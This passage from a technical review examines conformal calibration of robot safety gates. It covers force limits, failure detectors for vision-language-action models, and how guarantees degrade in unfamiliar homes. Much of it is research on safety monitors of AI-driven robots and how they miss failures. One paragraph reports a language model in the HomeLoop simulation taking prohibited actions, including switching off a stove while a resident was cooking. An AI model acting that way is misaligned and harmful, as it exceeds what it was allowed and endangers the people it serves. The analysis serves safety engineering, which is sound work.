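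Limiting the total distance between the reference and the arm works better. At a controller stiffness of 0.4 newtons per millimetre, a reference at most 25 mm ahead of the arm can produce no more than 10 newtons once the arm is at rest. The simulated insertions fit this calculation. Their final push of 7 cm would produce 28 newtons against an immovable object, but the 20-newton soft limit stops the reference after about 5 cm. The distance limit requires only a known controller stiffness, not statistics. It doesn't cover impacts, because a moving arm's momentum adds to the force.

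Facet-0 has a force limit for each phase of a task, from 8 newtons for seating a processor on its pins to 70 for pressing in a memory module. Exceeding a limit reduces the model's reward during training, and a test in which the robot exceeds one doesn't count as a success. The full system installed parts without exceeding the limits in 82% of 100 trials, compared with 15% for the best competing model. In a separate test, the robot learned to insert a memory module by practising and exceeded the force limit in 5% of practice episodes, compared with 20% and 90% for two other learning methods.

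Even a robot that never broke these limits could hurt someone, since 70 newtons already exceeds the 65 allowed on a face.

### Predicting the force

A calibrated force gate would first need a prediction of the contact force the next action will cause. Facet-0 makes this prediction, but Deng and colleagues report its accuracy as normalised scores rather than in newtons.

*Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates force from images, without a force sensor on the robot. The robot's soft gripper bends visibly when it presses on something. A neural network, trained on 47.5 minutes of video with matching sensor readings, converts the bending into newtons. On three new recordings, its average error was 0.91 newtons, compared with 4.20 for an estimate based on the gripper motor's current.

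The researchers then used these estimates to label demonstrations and trained a second network to act from them. This network proposes 32 actions, each with a force, and the robot carries out the one whose force is closest to a target. The robot picked berries undamaged in 11 of 15 attempts this way, compared with none when it used a single random proposal. For empty drinks cans, successes rose from 7 to 13 of 15.

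The predicted forces are useful for choosing between actions, but this doesn't show that they are accurate enough for a safety limit. The 0.91-newton error is for the first network, which estimates the force at the moment of the image. A gate needs the force an action will cause, and Chen and colleagues did not check the second network's predictions against a sensor. They also paired each action with the force at the same moment, whereas Deng and colleagues use the force one step later because a model can otherwise learn to reproduce contact that already exists.

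### Recording what happens under the looser limit

The second requirement is an upper bound on peak force, which designers could calculate the same way as the bound on the lurch in the drawer example. They would need far more recordings than the three that Chen and colleagues used for testing. With only three, each counted as one case, the lowest miss rate with a finite bound would be one in four.

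The third requirement is harder to meet, because the calibration data must come from a robot running under the looser limit. Suppose designers record 1,000 insertions under a soft limit of 10 newtons and want to know whether 20 would be safe. Many of the recorded peaks will be close to 10, because the robot stopped pushing there. In the recordings, a plug that would have slid in at 12 newtons looks the same as one that would have bent at 19. A bound calibrated on this data might be 11 newtons for nearly every plug, so the gate would open almost every time. The designers in the drawer example avoided this mistake by pulling every calibration drawer with the full 220 newtons.

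Contact Harness has recordings with a 20-newton limit only from attempts in which the model decided to raise the limit. These recordings could help measure how well that rule works, but they couldn't be used to calibrate a rule that raises the limit more often, because they don't show what would happen at 20 newtons in the attempts where the model kept the limit at 10.

Data for speed and distance limits are easier to collect, because developers can record how people move without a robot present. They can measure contact force only when the robot presses on something, so to collect data on excessive force they have to let it press too hard, on objects that may break and with nobody nearby.

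### Calibrating across jumps in contact

Force also behaves less smoothly than distance. A robot arm that is 1 mm lower than expected causes no force in the air, but 30 newtons if it is pressing rigidly on a person's clamped arm. Parts can also stick. In Shan and colleagues' simulated insertion, the peg stops 3 mm into the hole and advances only when the force exceeds 15 newtons.

Coverage averaged over all moments hides such jumps. If a robot touches something in only 5% of its camera frames, an upper bound of zero newtons achieves 95% coverage but is wrong in every frame with contact.

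*Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces* (Marques, Popov and Berenson, 2026) addresses this problem for position. An approximate model generates several possible next positions, called particles. The nonconformity score is the distance from the true next position to one of the nearest particles, for example the fourth nearest of eight. The method groups the calibration cases by the robot's state, its action and the kind of contact that followed, and gives each group its own threshold.

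The kind of contact is unknown before a movement, so the method calculates a region for each possible kind and combines these regions, leaving out impossible positions such as the inside of a wall. Its guarantee applies within each kind of contact as well as overall.

The researchers tested it on a simulated marble in a tilting maze and a simulated arm inserting a peg into a hole with about 1 mm of clearance. In both simulations, the actual movements differed systematically from the approximate model's. The target was 90% coverage.

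| Test and method | Free movement | Marble at a wall, or peg touching at a point | Marble in a corner, or peg touching along an edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marble, one threshold | 76.4% | 96.4% | 99.0% |
| Marble, a threshold for each group | 90.0% | 90.2% | 90.6% |
| Peg, one threshold | 83.1% | 96.7% | 93.1% |
| Peg, a threshold for each group | 91.0% | 90.1% | 90.3% |

A single threshold covers about 90% overall in both tests, but it misses too often in free movement and is too conservative in contact, because a wall restricts where the marble can go. For force, the pattern would probably be reversed, with nearly perfect predictions in the air and most misses in contact, when the robot could hurt someone.

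Better calibration also improved the peg insertion. The arm succeeded from 78% of 50 starting positions, compared with 48% for the next best methods and 14% without calibration. A variant that used the distance to the nearest particle succeeded from only 20%, even though its coverage was just as good. Marques and colleagues think the variant's more irregular regions made planning harder.

The method would be difficult to use in a home. It requires the robot's exact position and the location of every surface it might touch, and its guarantee covers only one movement at a time. Calibration took 70,000 simulated movements for the peg and more than 120,000 for each of six maze sections, for a miss rate of one in ten.

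It also bounds position rather than force. On an arm with spring-like control, designers could convert the position bound into a force bound, because the software knows the reference and the stiffness. At 0.4 newtons per millimetre, an uncertainty of 5 mm in the arm's resting position corresponds to 2 newtons. For a rigid arm pressing on something with a stiffness of 30 newtons per millimetre, the same 5 mm corresponds to 150 newtons, so the conversion is useful only for soft arms.

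A robot can measure force while it presses and stop near a chosen limit, as Contact Harness does, but it cannot measure where a person will be half a second from now. Even an accurate bound on force would not show whether the plug is pressing on a socket or a finger. A gate that raised the limit above what a finger can tolerate would also need a calibrated estimate of which one the plug is touching. In Contact Harness, the model itself judges this from the camera images.

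## Failure detectors tested on tasks they were not calibrated for

Contact Harness used one model both to push the plug and to judge whether pushing was safe. Developers can also train a second, much smaller network to predict when the first is about to fail. Several teams have built such failure detectors for vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot motions. Many of these detectors use conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold. Recent tests measure how well the threshold works on tasks and scenes missing from the calibration data.

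### How a detector scores an attempt

A VLA computes each movement in layers, and the numbers that pass between the layers are its internal state. In *SAFE*, which presents a failure detector of the same name, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) found that this state contains information about whether an attempt is succeeding, and that much of this information is similar across tasks.

1. The developers let the VLA attempt many tasks and label each attempt as a success or a failure.
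2. They train a small network to turn the internal state at each moment into a risk score. Every moment of a failed attempt counts as an example of failure, even the early part when nothing has gone wrong yet.
3. They score further attempts that they kept out of training, and use the successful ones to set a threshold for each moment.
4. In use, the detector raises an alarm as soon as the score exceeds the threshold, and the robot can stop, go back a step or ask for help.

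Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, write the threshold as

δₜ = μₜ + q

where μₜ is the average score of the successful calibration attempts at time t, and q is a margin. Conformal prediction sets q so that a new successful attempt stays below the threshold throughout with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Failed attempts play no part in this step, so the guarantee limits false alarms only, as it did for UNISafe.

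### When no alarm means a looser limit

SAFE is meant to make a robot more careful. Suppose a designer instead used it to let the arm move faster whenever there was no alarm. A false alarm would then be a false closing, because it would slow the arm unnecessarily. A missed failure, or one detected too late, would be a false opening, because the arm would still be moving at the higher speed as it tipped a pan off the hob.

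"Failure" in this research means that the robot did not complete its task, which is only loosely related to danger. A gripper that misses an object has failed but probably hurts nobody. An arm that brushes someone's elbow still counts as successful if it puts the pan in the right place. Before using such a detector to decide when to loosen a limit, designers would have to relabel the attempts by whether they needed the stricter limit. The miss rates below therefore indicate how well the method works, not how often a person would be hurt.

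### One threshold on familiar and unseen tasks

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of these thresholds in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*. Their detector, VLA-TuG, also scores the internal state, but they trained it only on the part of each failed attempt before the failure. They reasoned that including the later part would teach it to recognise attempts that had already failed, rather than those about to fail.

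This requires knowing when each failure began. The researchers used Google's Gemini model to mark the first moment in each video when the mistake was apparent or a human operator would have taken over. The labelling cost less than $50. Some of the marked times may be wrong, but shifting them later by up to two seconds did not change the detectors' ranking in the main simulation.

That simulation had 218 tasks with ten attempts each, and 1,258 of the 2,180 attempts failed. The researchers held tasks out of training and calibration in three ways.

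- **By task:** they held out 43 individual tasks, but similar ones could remain in the training data.
- **By combination:** they held out 56 tasks whose combination of skill, object and location was new, although each part was familiar.
- **By skill:** they held out every task that used a particular skill, such as pushing a button or stacking objects.

They trained, calibrated and tested the detector 14 times: three times each for the first two methods and once for each of eight skills. Each run had 66 to 90 successful attempts for calibration.

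The standard conformal method takes the highest score in each successful attempt and sorts these values. With 79 successes and a false-alarm target of 20%, the drawer formula sets the threshold at the 64th smallest value. The table compares this method with joint calibration, which the next part explains. "Met" means the measured rate on the test attempts was within the target.

| False-alarm target | Standard: met, familiar tasks | Standard: met, unseen tasks | Joint: early-detection target | Joint: runs certified | Joint: false-alarm target met, unseen | Joint: detection target met, unseen |
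|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 of 14 | 7 of 14 | none | 0 of 14 | – | – |
| 15% | 8 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 15% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 20% | 8 of 14 | 3 of 14 | 35% | 7 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 25% | 8 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 35% | 8 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| 30% | 8 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 45% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 40% | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 55% | 10 of 14 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 50% | 10 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 65% | 10 of 14 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

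On familiar tasks, the standard threshold kept the false-alarm rate within its target in only 57 to 71% of runs. This is consistent with the guarantee, which is marginal and so limits only the average rate. With a target of 20%, the average was 19.2%.

On unseen tasks, even the average missed the same target, rising to 37.2%. The threshold met the 10% target in half the runs, but met targets of 15% or more in at most 21% of runs.

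With the 20% target, the share of failures detected in time fell from 72.9% on familiar tasks to 61.8% on unseen ones, even though false alarms nearly doubled. More false alarms would be tolerable for a gate if they came with fewer missed failures.

The 14 runs are also not fully independent. The three runs that held out individual tasks all used the same 43, and the three that held out combinations all used the same 56, so the 14 runs covered only ten different sets of unseen tasks.

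### Certifying false alarms and detections together

Podolinsky and colleagues also calibrated VLA-TuG with Learn-then-Test, a method by Angelopoulos, Bates and three colleagues. The developers choose two targets, such as at most 20% false alarms and at least 35% of failures detected in time. The method tests each of 181 thresholds against both targets by counting errors on the calibration attempts, including the failed ones. It accepts a threshold only if such low error counts would be very unlikely if the true rates missed either target. If no threshold passes, the method does not certify any.

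This is the hold-out test from the drawer example, corrected for trying many thresholds. The researchers wanted 90% confidence overall, so they split the remaining 10% chance of error evenly across 40 sequences of tests, which allowed 0.25% for each. With 80 successful calibration attempts, a threshold can then pass the test for the 20% false-alarm target only if it raises an alarm on at most six of them (7.5%).

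On familiar tasks, both targets held in every certified run. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40 to 86% of certified runs and the detection target in 57 to 90%. Depending on the targets, the method did not certify four to seven of the 14 runs, and with a false-alarm target of 10% it certified none. An uncertified result is useful to a designer, since the standard method always returned a threshold in these tests. However, the number of uncertified runs depends partly on how the results were reported, because the researchers list the highest detection target that the method could certify in at least half of the runs.

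Most of joint calibration's advantage on unseen tasks probably comes from its stricter thresholds. With a 10% target, the standard method's false-alarm rate averaged 9.3% on familiar tasks and 15.6% on unseen ones, almost the same as the 10.4% and 15.5% for joint calibration with a 20% target. The comparison is rough because the joint figures leave out the uncertified runs, but it suggests that developers could get much of the same protection by setting the standard method's target to half the false-alarm rate they can accept.

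Podolinsky and colleagues use the two targets to calculate how many alarms are genuine, which is at least 58 to 71% depending on the targets. A gate needs the opposite figure, the share of attempts that fail although no alarm came in time. If π is the share of all attempts that fail, α the false-alarm target and β the detection target, Bayes' rule limits that share to

π(1 − β) / [π(1 − β) + (1 − π)(1 − α)]

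About 58% of the calibration attempts failed. With α = 20% and β = 35%, the certificate guarantees a failure rate of at most 53% among attempts without a timely alarm, which is only a small improvement on having no detector. For a robot that fails in 5% of attempts, the same targets would limit this rate to 4.1%. The measured rates were better than the targets. They imply that the failure rate among attempts without a timely alarm is about 39% on familiar tasks and 51% on unseen ones, if 58% of attempts fail in both.

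### How far detection itself declines

A failure detector's threshold could in principle be reset if it no longer fits the task, but a score that no longer separates failures from successes is harder to repair.

To measure this, Podolinsky and colleagues vary the threshold and plot the share of failures detected in time against the share of successes that raise a false alarm. They measure the area under this curve up to a 40% false-alarm rate, because a detector with more false alarms would be impractical, and express it as a percentage of the largest possible area. A perfect detector scores 100. Raising alarms at random at the start of attempts would score 20, because the detection rate would always equal the false-alarm rate.

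| Score | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New combinations | New skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from past successes and failures | 71.2 | 30.6 | 22.3 | 15.9 |
| SAFE, version with a memory of earlier steps | 62.5 | 40.4 | 41.2 | 30.1 |
| VLA-TuG | 67.8 | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
| Disagreement between successive plans | 24.6 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 21.5 |

The familiar-task column comes from the runs that held out whole skills.

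The distance score is a form of OOD detection. It measures how far the current internal state is from those in successful training attempts, and subtracts its distance from those in failed ones. Both distances account for how much the training data vary in each direction. In these runs, the score was the best of the nine methods on familiar tasks but the second worst on new skills, at 15.9. That is below the 20 for random alarms, although results varied so much between skills that the gap may be chance. The internal state during an unseen skill is presumably far from both groups, so the difference between the distances is no longer a good indicator of failure.

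A developer who compared detectors only on familiar tasks would therefore have picked one that barely works on new skills. The score based on successive plans, which is not trained on earlier attempts, was hardly any worse on new skills, but it was already poor on familiar tasks.

VLA-TuG declined the least of the three scores that had done well on familiar tasks, but its area on new skills was only slightly more than half its area on familiar ones. On a real arm with eight tasks, it fell from 47.6 on familiar tasks to 25.8 on a held-out one, slightly above SAFE's 25.1. These tests each had only 12 to 14 successful calibration attempts, too few for joint calibration to certify any pair of targets in at least half of the runs.

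VLA-TuG also predicts the kind of failure. This could help a gate, because a stuck arm is less serious than a dropped pan. On held-out tasks with the real arm, its top prediction was right 21.7% of the time, averaged over five kinds of failure. Always predicting the most common kind would score 20% on the same average.

### A detector that scored below a constant alarm

Rajaprakash and colleagues tested SAFE on altered scenes and instructions. They report F1, which combines missed failures and false alarms in one number:

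F1 = 2 × detected failures / (2 × detected failures + missed failures + false alarms)

A perfect detector scores 1. A detector that always predicts failure catches every failure but also gives a false alarm for every success. If 58 of 100 attempts fail, that detector scores 116 / (116 + 42), or 0.73.

A constant alarm got that score for one VLA, π0, on a real Franka arm. The test attempts included new objects, new tasks, clutter, different lighting and different starting positions. SAFE scored 0.41, averaged over false-alarm targets from 10% to 90%. At the 10% target, it scored 0.17, which implies that it detected only about a tenth of the failures.

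F1 overrates a detector that always raises an alarm, because it gives no credit for staying silent during a successful attempt. A gate that relied on such a detector would never open. SAFE's score rose steadily as the researchers accepted more false alarms, so SAFE was mostly missing failures, the errors that open a gate when it should stay closed. In the VLA-TuG tests, by contrast, unfamiliar tasks had mainly produced extra false alarms. Designers evidently can't assume that a threshold will err on the safe side when conditions change.

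Rajaprakash and colleagues propose SAFECAST, a method that adds deliberately altered attempts to the detector's training data, its calibration data, or both. To produce these attempts, they put distracting objects in the scene or reworded the instruction, then let the robot try again.

| VLA and setting | Always predict failure | SAFE | Altered attempts in training | Altered attempts in calibration | Both |
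|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Using altered attempts improved every average, but the average for π0 on the real arm stayed below that of a constant alarm. Training on altered attempts helped more than calibrating on them. With a strict false-alarm target of 2%, calibrating on altered attempts alone lowered F1 in all four settings, probably because successful attempts in a cluttered scene have higher risk scores, which raise the threshold so that more failures go undetected.

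More variety did not help either. The detector generally did worse when the researchers added unusual lighting, coloured tabletops and passive-voice instructions than when they used distracting objects and simple rewording. They also acknowledge that SAFECAST does not restore exchangeability, so its thresholds have no guarantee under a new kind of change.

### Detecting trouble without examples of failure

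SAFE and VLA-TuG need recordings of failures for training. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) avoids this by making four copies of a VLA with small random changes to some of the weights. The original controls the arm, and the score is the disagreement between the movements that all five versions propose. This substitutes for an ensemble without the need to train extra models.

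Lee and Har set each failure detector's threshold using 50 successful attempts under familiar conditions, with a false-alarm target of 5%. They then applied the thresholds unchanged to 6,000 simulated attempts in 12 sets of altered scenes. The percentage of failures missed plus the percentage of successes flagged averaged 48%, compared with 100% for random alarms. In the worst set, which had objects in new positions, the sum was 77%. They state that their guarantee covers only successful attempts under familiar conditions.

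In one failure that the method detected, the robot picked up a bowl correctly and then put it down where the plate had stood during training. The disagreement crossed the threshold before the mistake. On average, though, alarms came just over halfway through the failed attempts that the method detected, and a gate would have kept the speed and force limits loosened until then.

In a small test on a real arm, a robot trained to pick up a green cup had to pick up a black one. A detector that measured only the unfamiliarity of the internal state did better than the altered copies, perhaps because there was just one task. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) found that unfamiliarity is a poor guide to failure across a wider range of changes. Of 1,400 simulated attempts with an altered scene, instruction or starting position, 751 succeeded, so a gate that closed for every unfamiliar input would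 have closed unnecessarily in more than half of them.

VLA-Scope therefore first checks whether the input is unfamiliar and then estimates the risk of failure from the robot's movements and internal state. After 60 movements, on tasks held out of training, it ranked a random failed attempt as riskier than a random successful one 85% of the time. But the second stage runs only if the first finds something unfamiliar, and the first missed 39% of changed object layouts. In those cases the system returns no risk score, so a gate that opened whenever there was no score would open every time, even though Zhu and colleagues say that a missing score is not a prediction of success.

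### Calibrating on unsafe examples

Developers can limit missed failures directly by computing the threshold from unsafe situations instead of successful ones. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presented an early version of this method for robots. Mootz and colleagues applied the same principle to their filters for hazardous actions.

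The method needs a score that predicts how safe a situation is. The developers calculate it for a set of situations that turned out to be unsafe, and the system then issues a warning unless a new situation looks safer than nearly all of those. By the same ranking argument as for the drawer, 19 unsafe examples with the threshold at the highest of their scores give a 5% chance of a miss. For M unsafe examples, the bound that Luo and colleagues prove is

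P(no warning | unsafe) ≤ ε + 1/(M + 1)

where ε is a setting that the developers choose. A miss rate of one in 20 thus takes about 20 unsafe examples, and one in a thousand takes about a thousand. The researchers recommend half as many again, or about 30 for 5%, to keep false alarms down.

In a simulated grasping test with a miss target of 5%, the system missed 5% of the failed grasps and gave false alarms for 11% of the successful ones. When the researchers replaced the score with random numbers, the miss rate still met the target, but more than 90% of the successful grasps raised an alarm. The gate would then stay closed nearly all the time, as it would with a useless model of the drawer.

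The bound depends only on the unsafe examples, so it still holds if unsafe situations are rarer in use, as long as they are the same kind as those in the data.

Thirty examples give only a modest guarantee. It is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over calibration sets, and about one set of 30 in five leaves the true miss rate above 5%. Luo and colleagues argue that a guarantee for the particular threshold in use would need on the order of 1/ε² examples. For a miss rate of 5% at 95% confidence, the inequality they cite requires about 600 examples, even if the system misses none of them. The exact calculation from the drawer example requires only 59, also with no misses, provided that the examples are independent.

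For PL d, false openings must stay below one per million hours. A detector with a 5% miss rate would meet that limit only if the robot encountered no more than one unsafe situation in 50,000 hours.

Unsafe examples are scarce because failures damage things and a good robot seldom fails. If one attempt in a thousand endangers somebody, collecting 30 examples takes about 30,000 attempts. Nobody can stage the examples that matter most for a home robot, such as an arm swinging into a child.

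Luo and colleagues reduce the problem in their driving tests by defining "unsafe" as another car coming too close, which ordinary recordings capture even when there is no crash. They found 50 to 70 such cases in one dataset, and the false alarm rate on that dataset stayed below 1%. A model predicts where the other cars will go, and the predicted distance serves as the safety score. Since the recordings show what the cars did, poor predictions raise the number of false alarms but do not invalidate the limit on misses.

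Simulation can also supply the failures. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches a robot, real or simulated, and stops any attempt as soon as it looks unsafe. The method stores the robot's state at that moment and later raises an alarm whenever the robot comes too close to a stored state. Conformal prediction sets the alarm distance so that the alarm catches a chosen share of future unsafe states. The method calibrates by leaving out each stored state in turn, so developers need no separate calibration set and can work with as few as 25 unsafe examples.

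The guarantee then applies to further failures of the same policy under the same conditions, as judged by the same person. Feldman and colleagues advise developers to choose starting conditions that match the expected use. This is feasible for one of their tests, a drone flying through a gate. For a kitchen, developers would also have to simulate how a toddler moves, and the unsafe examples would lack any behaviour they left out.

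## From calibration data to a private home

The robot will work in a household that appears in none of the developer's data, no matter how many kitchens the developer simulates or records. A conformal guarantee holds in that home only if the household's episodes are exchangeable with the calibration episodes, and a home can violate this condition in several ways at once.

A private home has new rooms and objects, and a glass table or a black floor may be missing from every calibration recording. People who walk past a robot in a laboratory are usually adults, while a home may have a toddler who sits down behind the arm or a cat that jumps onto the counter. The home also changes over months, for example when the toddler learns to run, someone comes back from hospital on crutches, or grease builds up on the camera. Episodes from one home resemble each other, for example when the same two people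 empty the same dishwasher every evening. Finally, people react to the robot, so they may stand elsewhere or reach differently once it moves faster.

Recordings from more homes help with new rooms and unfamiliar people, but not with changes after the sale or reactions to speeds the robot has never been run at.

### Conformal prediction in an office kitchen

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to determine when a robot should ask a person what to do. In the system it describes, KnowNo, a language model reads a description of the scene and a request, then proposes four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. Conformal prediction sets a probability cut-off, and the system discards any option below it. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and if several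 remain, it asks for help.

For the kitchen test, a mobile robot stood at a counter in an office kitchen with drawers, a microwave, a portable stove and three waste bins. Each scene had three objects from a list of 18, mostly drinks and snacks. The requests came in seven types, some ambiguous ("Put the Coke in the drawer" when there were two drawers) or dangerous (putting a bowl in the microwave when one of the two bowls was metal). The target was 85% success.

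| Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Same probabilities without conformal calibration | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The researchers tuned the second method to match KnowNo's planning success, so the benefit of calibration is that the robot asks fewer questions. KnowNo met its target for plans but not for completed tasks. Its guarantee assumes that the text describes every relevant object, that the robot can carry out the chosen step and that the person answers correctly.

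KnowNo acted without asking in a third of the trials. If all the wrong plans were in that third, 39% of its unassisted actions were wrong (13% divided by 33%). This is the same problem as with the drawer gate.

The guarantee also covers only scenes drawn from the same list of objects and requests as the 400 calibration scenes. Ren and colleagues suggest that a future robot could collect a calibration set with its user at home. Labelling 400 scenes took them an hour and a half, but those labels were answers to written questions, whereas a gate for speed or force would need 400 physical trials.

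*Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham et al., 2024) extended the approach to uncertainty about what a person intends. The robot asks for help only if the plausible intentions call for different actions, and developers can limit several risks at once, such as how often it fails and how often it asks. It needed 5 to 30% less help than the baseline methods. The guarantee still requires independent scenarios from one fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover a move to a new home.

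### Tests in unfamiliar homes

Several teams have since tested robots in homes that were not in the training data. They measured how well the robots finished chores, which is only indirectly related to how often a gate would open when it should not.

In *π0.5* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence tested a VLA in three kitchens and three bedrooms in real homes. The robots put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, and succeeded consistently at a variety of tasks in each home. *SimVLA* (2026) describes a model trained in simulation and tested in a mock kitchen, a pantry and one real home. Only two of the five tasks took place in the real home, with ten trials for each task and method. Even ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, and would not establish the failure rate in a second home.

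Figure AI ran a much larger test of its humanoid robot in September 2026. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, announced that it had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese news report by 腾讯科技, describes the rules. The robot had to put away 13 to 15 toys, make a bed, or fold towels and place them in a basket. It had practised these chores elsewhere, but the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to it. Figure used one fixed version of the model for each chore and gave no credit for partial success.

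The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to another Chinese report, 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A model with the same chore training, but without pretraining on recordings of human behaviour, succeeded in 9%. The survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that the company ran the evaluation itself and counted any trial with a safety intervention as a failure. That is a strict rule for measuring chores, but it counts a badly folded towel and a near-collision in the same way, so the 44% failure rate doesn't show how often the robot was dangerous.

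*HomeLoop* (2026) shows more clearly how performance changes between homes, although only in simulation. Google's language model Gemma controlled a robot and connected household devices in one main house and then in ten others. The comparison covered 174 combinations of home and task that a scripted program could complete. Gemma passed 42.0% of them, compared with 60.3% on the same tasks in the main house.

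Gemma took prohibited actions in 15 episodes in the new homes and in none in the main run. It switched off the stove while a resident was cooking in seven of the eight homes that included the task. A developer who had tested only the main house would have counted no prohibited actions and might have calibrated a gate on that basis.

There is less evidence about long periods. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, warns that reliability over minutes does not imply reliability over days, and cites a robot that folded laundry in a new home for over two hours. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) notes that long deployments reveal problems that short trials rarely expose, and recommends logging network drops, clock drift and failed docking from the start. Developers also need records of the harm that failures cause, but *Failing Gracefully*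 (2026) reports that such data from real service robots are scarce.

### Fifty homes with 200 episodes each

Suppose a manufacturer records 200 episodes in each of 50 homes and scores each episode by its worst prediction error. If it treats the 10,000 scores as exchangeable with a score from a customer's home, the drawer formula allows a miss rate as low as one in 10,001.

That would be wrong, because 200 episodes from one home share the same people, furniture and lighting. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, distinguish between predicting for a subject already in the data and predicting for a new one. For a new home, the manufacturer can assume at most that the 51 homes, and the episodes within each home, are exchangeable with each other. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical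 data*, call this hierarchical exchangeability.

The simplest valid method picks one episode at random from each of the 50 homes and discards the rest. The score of a random episode from the customer's home is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 51 when ranked with the other 50. Even if the manufacturer uses the largest of the 50 scores as its threshold, it can only guarantee a miss rate of at most 1/51, or about 2%. To guarantee a lower rate, the bound would have to be infinite, so the gate would never loosen the robot's limits.

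Recording 200,000 episodes in each home would not change this. The manufacturer could also use the worst of each home's 200 episodes as that home's score. This would give a much stronger promise, covering all of the customer's first 200 episodes together, but the chance of breaking it still could not go below 1/51. If one home in 51 has something that always violates the bound, such as a dog that snatches things from the gripper, there is a 37% chance that none of the 50 test homes has it.

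Using one random episode per home wastes data, and another draw could give a quite different threshold. Dunn and colleagues therefore repeat the draw many times and combine the results. The provable bound on the miss rate doubles to 2α, although in practice the miss rate stays close to α.

Lee and colleagues keep all the data and give every home the same total weight. With K homes and Nₖ episodes in home k, the weights are

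1 / ((K + 1) × Nₖ) for each score from home k, and 1 / (K + 1) for an infinite score

The infinite score stands for the unknown home. The threshold is the smallest value for which the weights of all scores at or below it sum to at least 1 − α. Here each episode's score has a weight of 1/10,200, and the infinite score has a weight of 1/51.

| Target miss rate | Threshold if all episodes count as exchangeable | Threshold if homes count equally |
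|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,501st smallest score | 9,690th smallest score |
| 2% | 9,801st | 9,996th |
| 1% | 9,901st | infinite |

At a 5% target miss rate, the correction is modest. At 1%, the manufacturer needs calibration data from at least 99 homes, and at one in a million it needs 999,999. Figure's 30 homes could support a miss rate of 1/31 at best. The same reasoning applies to people. The motion predictor was calibrated on one person, so without further assumptions it could not guarantee a miss rate below 50% for someone new.

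The guarantee is also an average over homes. A 5% miss rate could mean that the bound fails in 5% of episodes in every home, or that it always fails in one home in 20. Lee and colleagues have a second method that limits this concentration of failures, but its bounds are wider when the model is poor. The method requires repeated outcomes for the same input, such as many pulls on the same drawer.

Calibrating in the customer's own home avoids differences between homes. With 200 episodes from that home, the floor falls to 1/201. But a household with two jammed drawers a week would take almost two years to produce them, and the robot would have to pull with the full 220 newtons each time, before anyone knew whether that was safe. Remote operators could help collect episodes. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that the 1X NEO comes with remote supervision for chores it can't yet do alone.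 But an operator moves the arm differently from the model, so the two kinds of episode may not be exchangeable.

### How much coverage a shift can cost

The hierarchical methods assume that the customer's home comes from the same population as the test homes. This assumption fails if the test homes all belonged to employees without children.

The total variation distance measures how far apart two sets of conditions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event, from 0 for identical conditions to 1 for conditions with nothing in common. A miss is an event, so for a fixed threshold

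miss rate in the new home ≤ miss rate in the old conditions + distance

If the bound has 99% coverage under the old conditions and the distance is 0.1, its coverage in the new home can fall to 89%. Suppose the calibration data include no toddlers, a toddler is nearby in a tenth of the new home's episodes, and the bound fails in all of those episodes. If the other nine tenths match the old conditions, coverage is 0.9 × 99%, or 89.1%.

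That is eleven times as many misses as before. With a target of one in a million, the same distance would allow a miss rate of 10%, so the calibration would hardly matter. If a gate opens in a fifth of cases, an overall miss rate of 11% could mean that the bound fails 55% of the time when the gate is open.

This is the worst case, and many changes reduce coverage by less. The loss depends on the distance between the distributions of nonconformity scores in the calibration data and in the home. New wallpaper can change every image without changing the prediction errors, in which case coverage stays the same.

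A manufacturer can more easily show that the distance is large than show that it is small. In the *HomeLoop* comparison, success fell by 18 percentage points, so the distance between the old and new conditions was at least about 0.18. The false-alarm rate of the VLA failure detectors rose by the same amount on unseen tasks. But to show that no relevant event has become more likely by even one in a million, the manufacturer would need at least as much data from the new home as it would need to measure the miss rate there directly.

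### Reweighting the calibration data

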